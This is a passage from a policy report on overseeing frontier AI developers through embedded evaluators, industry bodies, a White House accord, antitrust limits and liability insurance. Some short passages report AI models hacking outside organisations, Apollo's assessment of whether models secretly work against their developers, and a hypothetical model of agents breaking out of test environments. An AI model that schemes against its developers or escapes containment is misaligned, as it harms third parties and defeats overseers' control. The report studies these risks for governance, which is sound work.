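Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the top of the three tiers of access the company is setting up. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so the public may not learn of an embarrassing finding unless Anthropic allows it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they examine or depend on it for money, but an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish depends on it in another way.

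OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October it fired three employees. Two of them believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this and said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, that fear harms an audit, because auditors depend on staff who will talk to them.

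On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
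- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish results.

Goodfire's job sounds more like consulting than auditing, since its main audience is the company it is examining. The other three come closer to an audit, but they have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in its announcement.

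Small details in Apollo's terms can decide what the public learns. Its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, and Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined.

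NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

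The commentator thezvi welcomes the pilot and its choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. OpenAI is letting credible outsiders see unreleased models and training data when no law requires it to, but the assessors need permission to talk to OpenAI staff, which very few employees need.

### When the auditor can only publish

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published a paper in September 2026 on capture and on audits that cannot compel change. Capture happens when an overseer gradually takes on the interests of the company it oversees. Embedded evaluators are especially vulnerable because they share an office with the people they examine, may hope to work there one day, and can lose their access if the relationship deteriorates.

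Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners. They also work for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only tell the public what it found.

Publication can still be very effective, especially if customers, insurers or courts take notice. It is least effective in the worst cases, which was Khan's objection to OpenAI's plan for CAISI.

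California may go further by requiring embedded evaluators and setting standards for audits. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to do so, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If the state requires evaluators, it should choose or approve them itself and protect employees who speak to them. It should also receive serious findings at the same time as the developer, so that someone with the power to stop a release learns of the danger beforehand.

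## Using industry bodies to set and enforce common rules

An industry body can do more than publish findings if its members agree in advance to accept inspections and penalties. Companies rarely volunteer for serious inspections or penalties, so self-regulation usually needs outside help to become binding.

Careless companies must have a strong reason to join an industry body, or they will stay out. People who understand the work must inspect the members, and a member that does badly must lose something it values. A public regulator must also be ready to step in when the body is too lenient. American nuclear operators and stockbrokers both work under all these conditions, though the arrangements differ greatly.

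### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American utility that owned a reactor, including the careful ones. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. The team watches operators work, questions staff and compares the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

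INPO doesn't publish the ratings. Secrecy encourages staff to speak openly, but it also prevents the public from judging INPO. The chief executives do see one another's results. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president presented them, starting with the best. An executive with a failing plant sat among peers who knew that an accident there could close their reactors too.

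Bad ratings also raise insurance premiums, because INPO shares its ratings with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the plants against property damage. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to carry property insurance. Operators would therefore find it very hard to leave INPO, even though the law does not require membership.

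INPO's peer pressure on the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, worked much better once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised them for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then condemned the managers in a letter to the utility's board, and the top executives soon left.

American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the decades after 1979. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Both bodies missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

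### How FINRA disciplines brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, relies less on embarrassment than on formal penalties. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members' books, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public, so even large members have to take FINRA seriously.

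The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA by approving most of its rules and hearing appeals from members that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A private body with the power to close a business needs this kind of check, but it also slows enforcement.

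Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, compare FINRA with the General Time Convention, through which American railroads agreed on time zones and track gauges. The railroads needed little government help because they all gained from matching. Rules that cost members money are harder to keep, and Hadfield and Freedman argue that private governance on its own soon reaches its limits. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he runs Fathom, but the history supports him here. Supervision can still fail, as it did with Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage belonged to FINRA. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

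*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies set up some of these systems and industry consortia set up others. All of them combined capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance and ways to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

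Mitch and colleagues then judged four possible arrangements for AI security:

| Arrangement | Expected security | Expected compliance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforces standards | High | High | The law covers every high-risk developer |
| Government buys only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Only companies that want federal business take part |
| An industry body certifies developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | A company that stays out risks only its reputation |
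| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | Low | Low | Each company chooses its own practices |

A voluntary body has to keep its requirements mild so that companies don't leave. But companies may be more sincere in following rules they helped write, and those rules may suit the technology better. The scores are the researchers' judgements about hypothetical schemes and cover only security, but they suggest that government could make a practical improvement by refusing to buy from developers that an industry body had not certified. This would make membership valuable without creating a new regulator.

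### The Frontier Model Forum and its planned successor

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as safety frameworks and has helped fund outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This work is useful, but the Forum doesn't rate, inspect or fine its members.

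Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more powerful body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by early 2027, without government oversight. SAFA would then lack the federal supervision and compulsory membership that give FINRA most of its power.

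The companies had wanted a federal role. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body but stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese summary of the report by 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first, which lets any large developer that dislikes the plan easily delay government involvement.

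SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and spell out what developers' voluntary promises mean in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also decide who is qualified to audit AI companies. This last job is the most worrying, because the companies being audited could disqualify an auditor for being too strict. The working group was considering METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, although METR would presumably need SAFA's approval as an auditor. A public agency could prevent both conflicts by approving the auditors itself.

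### What the White House accord has produced

The federal government chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
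3. An independent outsider will check the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The layers are sensible, but each company controls all of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor or test method. The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and this wording is loose enough that OpenAI might count some of its embedded assessors. The signatories also promised to meet to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

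In October Trump appointed the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, to lead a task force on AI. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it commissioned the president's science advisers to study the risks. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

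The first deadlines came on 3 December, when the task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

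Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement." The meeting added dates, which outsiders can check. But Osprey, the invented company from earlier, could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December and holding a board meeting on 30 January, before anyone had audited anything. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no date for finishing an audit and no clear penalty for missing a deadline. He also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which would give the Forum more influence but no power over its members.

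The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might sue a signatory that falsely advertised its compliance. A company that openly ignored the accord would be much harder to sue.

Compared with the older bodies, the AI arrangements have the largest gaps in membership and penalties:

| | INPO | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned | White House accord |
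|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | In practice, to get insurance | Yes, by law | No | No | No |
| Who inspects? | INPO staff and other operators | FINRA staff | Nobody | Outside testers, perhaps SAFA too | An auditor the company hires |
| What does a bad result cost? | Embarrassment and higher premiums | Fines, suspension or expulsion | At most, membership | Undecided | Nothing specified |
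| Which regulator can step in? | NRC | SEC | None | None | None with power to enforce it |

Voluntary membership also lets developers choose the promises that suit them, so each agreement covers a different group. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November and agreed to some independent testing, but Google and Meta did not.

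### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law also limits what these bodies can do. In the United States, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and agreements to fix prices or limit output are the clearest violations. Suppose Osprey and a rival consider three agreements:

1. They will warn each other about attacks that get past their safety filters.
2. They will use the same test for help with biological weapons, but each will decide what to do about the results.
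3. Neither will release a more capable model before June.

The first is probably lawful. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they didn't also discuss prices or business plans. The second is also fairly safe because each company still makes its own decisions. The third limits output, and as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on pace or release dates.

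A safety motive wouldn't automatically make the third agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1975 it had let members of the New York Stock Exchange fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. Public supervision can therefore make joint decisions lawful as well as stricter, but SAFA would not have that supervision.

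Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could shut out new rivals. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

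The sceptics have the better case on the first two agreements. The Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance, and companies can already ask it whether it would object to a plan. Existing guidance does leave a gap for a joint slowdown, but an exemption would let the leading companies decide how long everyone waits. Congress could instead require a waiting period, as Amodei himself has proposed, without any agreement among competitors.

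Antitrust law also limits punishment. If large customers bought only from developers that SAFA had approved, a refusal to approve a rival could look like an illegal boycott. The danger is greatest for developers of open models, which SAFA's planners don't expect to include in the first round of evaluations. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a public agency would help, as they do for brokers.

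### Will developers police one another?

Rees's title comes from the idea that each nuclear operator was a hostage to the others, since one bad accident could turn the public against them all. AI developers may be in a similar position. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and a disaster at one company would probably bring stricter rules for every company. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Zuckerberg goes further, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

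Competition weakens that argument. Suppose a disaster at any of five developers would cost each of them $200 billion, and one of the five, Osprey, could reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point by delaying a model for three months. The delay would save each company an expected $2 billion (0.01 × $200 billion), or $10 billion across the industry. But if Osprey lost $5 billion of business to rivals while it waited, it would be $3 billion worse off overall.

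Now suppose all five wait and each reduces the chance by one point. Each company saves $10 billion. They don't lose customers to one another, so the delay might cost each of them only $1 billion in postponed sales. All five are better off with a common rule, but each would gain another $3 billion by breaking it while the others waited. Developers who share a reputation therefore have good reason to want a rule, but too little reason to obey it without inspections and penalties. The rule in this example is also an agreement to delay jointly, which antitrust law makes risky.

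Peer inspection would be harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. When the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most were local monopolies, so an engineer visiting another utility's plant couldn't take its customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

Elon Musk proposed in September that AI companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to hide a competitor's faults, so they could help ease the shortage of auditors. But they could also exaggerate those faults to delay a competitor, or go easy on one another after several companies have had similar accidents. It would be safer to follow the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and put permanent staff in charge of inspections, with rivals' engineers joining only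 for tests that don't expose trade secrets.

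## Pricing a developer's risk so that safety pays

An insurer could make cutting corners less profitable by charging careless developers more. For this to work, the insurer has to cover enough of the harm and be able to tell which developers are careless.

### Why a developer spends too little

Suppose a developer spends *x* dollars a year on safety. The yearly probability of a disaster is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The disaster would cause harm *H*, and the developer has assets *A*. It can't lose more than it owns, so if it considers only money, it chooses *x* to minimise:

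*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *H* and *A*)

Society bears the whole harm, so its best choice minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*. The difference between the two formulas is the judgment-proof problem.

Kestrel, an invented developer, has assets of $50 billion. Each year it has a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster that would do $500 billion of harm. It could cut that chance to 0.1% by spending $300 million a year on safety work.

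- For society, the expected harm falls from $1 billion a year (0.002 × $500 billion) to $500 million. The work costs $300 million and saves $500 million, so it is well worth doing.
- For Kestrel, the expected loss falls from $100 million a year (0.002 × $50 billion) to $50 million. It would be paying $300 million to save $50 million, so it doesn't do the work.

Kestrel would need assets of at least $300 billion before the threat of lawsuits alone made the work worthwhile, because 0.001 × $300 billion is $300 million.

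### What happens when Kestrel buys insurance

Insurance replaces some or all of Kestrel's expected loss with a premium. It gives Kestrel a new reason to be safe only if the premium falls when *x* rises. The table compares three policies with going uninsured. For simplicity, the risk-based premiums equal the claims the insurer expects to pay, with nothing added for overheads or profit.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the safety work | Yearly cost with it | Does Kestrel do the work? |
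|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $350 million | No |
| Full cover, risk-based premium | $1,000 million | $800 million | Yes |
| $5 billion of cover, risk-based premium | $110 million | $355 million | No |
| Full cover, flat premium of $750 million | $750 million | $1,050 million | No |

With full cover at a risk-based premium, Kestrel's costs match society's, so it makes the right choice. But it would not buy this policy voluntarily. Even with the safety work, the policy raises its yearly cost from $100 million to $800 million, mostly to pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear.

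The $5 billion policy is too small to add much to Kestrel's incentive to do the safety work. The work cuts the premium from $10 million to $5 million, and a disaster would still take everything Kestrel owns. Altogether, the work saves Kestrel $55 million, only slightly more than it would save with no insurance.

The flat premium makes things worse. Suppose Kestrel found a cheaper way to halve the risk, for $40 million a year. With no insurance it would do this, because it would save $50 million. Full cover at a flat premium creates moral hazard, because Kestrel would save nothing by reducing the risk and so wouldn't do it.

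To have enough cover, Kestrel would need a risk-priced policy of at least $250 billion, because its assets and policy limit together have to reach $300 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the practical limit for one company at about $20 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company didn't fund the article. With $20 billion of cover, the safety work would save Kestrel $70 million a year, which could pay for some useful precautions but not for this work.

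### What an underwriter needs to know

An underwriter decides whom an insurer covers and at what price. To set a risk-based premium for Kestrel, the underwriter would need loss data, a causal model, precautions that outsiders can observe, and a contract that can change during its term.

A car insurer can price risk using data from thousands of crashes, but an AI insurer would expect to see only one disaster in a century if five developers each had a 0.2% yearly chance of causing one. AI insurers do have some data on smaller incidents. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked or gained access to outside organisations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). These cases can help an underwriter estimate how often models escape, but not how often an escape turns into a catastrophe.

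An insurer without enough data on past losses can build a causal model, which estimates the probability of each step leading to a loss. Insurers already do this with physical models of hurricanes and network models of cyberattacks. Suppose Kestrel's agents try to break out of their test environment ten times a year, one attempt in ten gets through, and one escape in 500 becomes a disaster. The yearly probability of a disaster is 10 × 1/10 × 1/500, or 0.2%. If stronger barriers let through only one attempt in 20, it falls to 0.1%.

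Testers can estimate the first two numbers, but the third is a guess. If only one escape in 5,000 became a disaster, the barriers would still halve the risk, but they would save society only $50 million a year and wouldn't be worth $300 million. So the underwriter can't set the right discount just by knowing that Kestrel is twice as safe as a rival. Parts of such a model exist for frontier AI, but nobody has a reliable way to turn test results into the probability of a disaster.

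An insurer won't give a discount for safety work it can't verify. Kestrel needs a discount of at least $300 million to cover the cost of the work, or 60% of the $500 million by which the work reduces expected harm. If the underwriter could verify only half the improvement, the discount would be $250 million and Kestrel wouldn't do the work. Outside auditors can already check some precautions, such as security controls and whether staff ran the promised tests, but it is much harder to check whether a model would secretly work against its developer. An insurer would also need access as good as METR's at Anthropic and permission to use the findings to set a price.

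**A contract that can change.** Suppose Kestrel buys a one-year policy in January and starts using a far more capable model internally in March. If the premium stays the same until December, it won't reflect Kestrel's riskiest decision of the year. The policy should therefore require Kestrel to report such changes in advance and let the insurer raise the price, add conditions or suspend cover. Commercial insurers already write clauses about changes in risk, so this is the easiest of the four to supply, though deciding which changes count is difficult.

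### What insurers can do besides change the price

An insurer that can't calculate the right discount can make the safety work a condition of cover. Under the flat premium, Kestrel has no reason to spend the $300 million, but the insurer would gain $500 million a year in lower expected claims, so it could even share the cost. Kestrel would agree only if it had to have insurance and couldn't get it from a less demanding insurer.

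Refusing cover is the strongest form of this pressure. If the law required insurance, a refusal would stop a developer like Kestrel from operating, much as losing a licence would, but without that requirement Kestrel could operate uninsured.

A deductible leaves the first part of any loss with the customer, which reduces moral hazard, but it can't make a company care about harm beyond what the company can pay for. If Kestrel had to bear the first $50 billion of the loss, it would again save only $50 million from the safety work.

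Insurers can also inspect their customers and fund safety research, but their willingness to do so depends on how much they stand to lose. Small policies therefore weaken the insurer's incentive to reduce risk as well as the developer's. With a $5 billion policy, for example, halving Kestrel's risk saves the insurer just $5 million a year. An audit at one of the two highest AI Assurance Levels could cost about that much, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for one.

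An insurer has more reason to fund safety research when it covers several developers. Suppose a $15 million project would halve the risk at five companies, each with a $5 billion policy. A single insurer covering all five would save $25 million in the first year and could fund the project alone. If five insurers each covered one company, each would save only $5 million and might wait for another to pay.

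### Where insurance could correct a developer's judgment

Trout asks when insurance has a net regulatory effect, meaning that insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages through moral hazard. He first looks for distortions, the reasons a company takes too little care even though it faces liability. These determine how much insurers could improve the company's care. He then looks at the conditions that determine how much of that improvement insurers are likely to achieve.

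He expects insurance to help least with faulty products, because a developer already loses customers over them, for example when its chatbot keeps inventing facts. Insurance could help more when a developer harms people who aren't its customers, as when a model escapes during a test and attacks other companies. It could help most when such accidents are rare and very large, because a developer can go for years without seeing the harm its carelessness could cause.

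The table sets out the main distortions he considers in frontier AI.

| Distortion | Effect on developers | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| A race for market share | Preventing rare disasters wins few customers | Require a minimum level of safety from every developer it covers |
| Research that others can copy | Each company pays for research that also helps its rivals | Fund research for all its customers |
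| A shared reputation | A careless company puts the others' business at risk | Inspect them all and enforce common rules |
| Overconfidence | Founders underestimate rare disasters | Charge a premium based on an outsider's estimate |
| Hope of a government rescue | Companies expect taxpayers to bear part of the loss | Arrange private money before a disaster |
| Too few assets | Smaller companies can't pay for the harm they might cause | Charge for some of that harm in advance |

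The last row is the problem in the Kestrel example, but Trout concludes that it isn't the main problem for the largest developers. He tests whether each company could pay a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many startups might go bankrupt. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money from investors. He used valuations from early 2025, $300 billion for OpenAI and about $60 billion for Anthropic, which are now far too low.

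Trout chose $20 billion for the test because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover. The test doesn't show that these companies could pay for every disaster, and even a very rich developer might be unable to pay for one that caused $500 billion of harm. Most of the losses that insurers can cover in full are ones the largest developers could pay themselves, and most losses too large for those developers are also too large to insure.

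A premium based on a better estimate of the risk can also correct a developer's overconfidence, even if the developer could pay for all the harm itself. If Kestrel had $500 billion, it could pay for the whole disaster. But if it believed that its risk was only a tenth of the true figure, it would expect the safety work to cut the probability from 0.02% to 0.01%, saving 0.0001 × $500 billion, or $50 million. It would expect the same saving if it judged the risk correctly but had to pay for only a tenth of the harm. Trout suspects that the race favors overconfident companies, because the one most willing to build a powerful system quickly may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

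Insurers may also misjudge the risk, since they have never seen an AI catastrophe either. Trout argues that they have long experience of other rare disasters and face regulators who test whether they could survive one. This is a reason to expect insurers to be more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate.

Premiums alone won't solve the problem of AI companies racing each other. Trout acknowledges that even with a fair premium, companies would still have to trade off safety research against research that wins customers. A startup may also worry more about losing its investors next year than about a disaster that will probably never happen. Insurers could still prevent the worst carelessness by setting the same conditions for every company, since they don't care which customer wins.

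His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive but not conclusive. In one survey, about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also points to reports of rushed safety tests, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. None of this measures how much safety spending would be worth its cost. Anthropic's recent delay in training a new model suggests that competition doesn't determine every decision developers make.

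Several conditions for success look favourable. There are few frontier developers, and they are large, so an insurer could afford to examine each one closely. If it covered very large losses, it would have to identify dangerous customers before they made claims. Trout thinks that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would do best, but that developers won't create one for catastrophic risks unless the law pushes them to.

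Other conditions for pricing AI risk are less favorable. Trout finds that insurers can usually price a known danger even without knowing its probability, but they struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. Insurers also need to know what courts will make their customers pay for, which is still unclear for AI agents.

### What liability law has to supply first

A liability insurer pays for harm only when its customer is legally responsible. In the Kestrel example, full cover worked because courts would make the developer pay for all the harm. If victims could recover only half of it, the insurer's expected claims would halve. The safety work would then cut the premium by only $250 million, so Kestrel would again decide not to spend $300 million on it. For the work to pay for itself, victims would have to recover at least 60% of the harm.

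Liability can affect a developer only if someone is able to sue it. Business customers have contracts with developers, but the terms may not support a claim. One large AI provider's updated terms make customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If this moves the cost to the customer, the customer's insurer will set a price for it. The developer then has less reason to change how it trains the model, and the customer can't change the training. People who aren't customers, such as someone whose computers an AI agent attacks, have not agreed to those terms.

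The victim must then prove the case, which in negligence means showing that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. Experts in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) warn that this becomes harder when a user directs an agent to do wrong or when several people have modified an open model. A victim may not even know there is a case. *AI Gone Rogue* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't detected the intrusion themselves.

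An insurer might also find it cheaper to prevent lawsuits than to prevent harm, for example by helping Kestrel hide evidence of carelessness. Strict liability makes such evidence matter less. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying it to events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. The developer's liability would be capped, and only the developer would be liable, so insurers wouldn't have to cover several companies for the same loss.

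He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce activity without producing more care. Whether that's true depends on how much it costs to be safer. With a $200 billion cap, Kestrel's work would cut a fully risk-based premium by $200 million, which is less than the work costs. With a $300 billion cap, the savings would be just enough to pay for it. A cap makes insurance easier to provide but can remove the incentive to take the most expensive precautions.

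### The bills that would make it easier to sue

People harmed when an AI model hacks their systems may already be able to recover damages under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act allows private lawsuits and has a standard based on recklessness, so a company that switched off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks might have to pay. Prosecutors would have a much harder case if they had to prove that the developer intended its model to break in.

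Three proposals in Congress would make the position clearer:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable for hacking if they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do and failed to take reasonable precautions. It would also cover businesses that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* notes that developers could face criminal as well as civil liability.
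- Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported the draft on 7 October. Crowell & Moring list it with the Hawley and Murphy bill as a way to hold companies liable for hacking.
- The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. People could sue over a defective design or a missing warning, and some claims would use strict liability. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

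The first bill could help insurers by making reasonable safeguards part of the legal test, since they could require the same safeguards as a condition of cover. But "reasonable" would still need a technical definition, and insurance cannot protect a customer from a prison sentence. The AI LEAD Act applies to many kinds of harm besides hacking, so it could have a larger effect on premiums.

Like the FRONTIER Act, these proposals will have to be reintroduced in January unless they pass first. They have some support outside Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

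### Punishing the disaster that nearly happened

Making it easier to sue doesn't help if a disaster does more damage than anyone could pay for. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge a developer for the risk of such a disaster when it causes a smaller accident of the same kind. Besides compensating the victim, the developer would pay punitive damages that reflect the disaster the same conduct could have caused.

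Suppose one of Kestrel's models escapes and causes $100 million of damage before staff shut it down. The court finds that the same carelessness would cause 1,000 accidents like this for every $10 trillion disaster. It orders Kestrel to pay the $100 million plus another $10 billion, which is $10 trillion divided by 1,000. If every such accident brought the same penalty, developers would pay the expected cost of the disaster without waiting for it to happen.

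This is an ingenious way around the judgment-proof problem, because Kestrel can pay $10.1 billion but not $10 trillion. But the court would have to estimate the ratio of accidents to disasters, which nobody knows. If the true ratio were 100 to 1, the right penalty would be $100 billion, and Kestrel would be judgment-proof again. The method also fails if no smaller accident comes before the disaster.

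American law would have to change too. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The ratio here is 100 to 1. Some states, including California and New York, also generally forbid companies from insuring against punitive damages. A developer there would have to pay the penalty itself, which avoids the moral hazard of insurance, but an insurer couldn't turn the penalty into a yearly premium.

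### Harm beyond any premium

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it. Trout hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction if the two have the same causes. Better barriers around an untrustworthy model might help with both. But an insurer would have no financial reason to pay for a precaution that prevented only extinction.

Premiums also can't reflect harm that nobody can trace. If thousands of agents from several developers reacted to one another and crashed a financial market, investigators might never establish whose model was at fault. Insurers would therefore expect few successful claims and offer developers little discount for precautions against such a crash. Even if every developer has insurance, government has to deal with both kinds of harm through rules that apply before the harm occurs.

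## Checking whether insurers have reduced harm in other industries

The Kestrel example shows that a well-informed insurer could make a developer safer by charging it for risk. Insurers in other industries have had the chance to do something similar for more than a century, and legal scholars still disagree about how often they have succeeded.

### What the two sides disagree about

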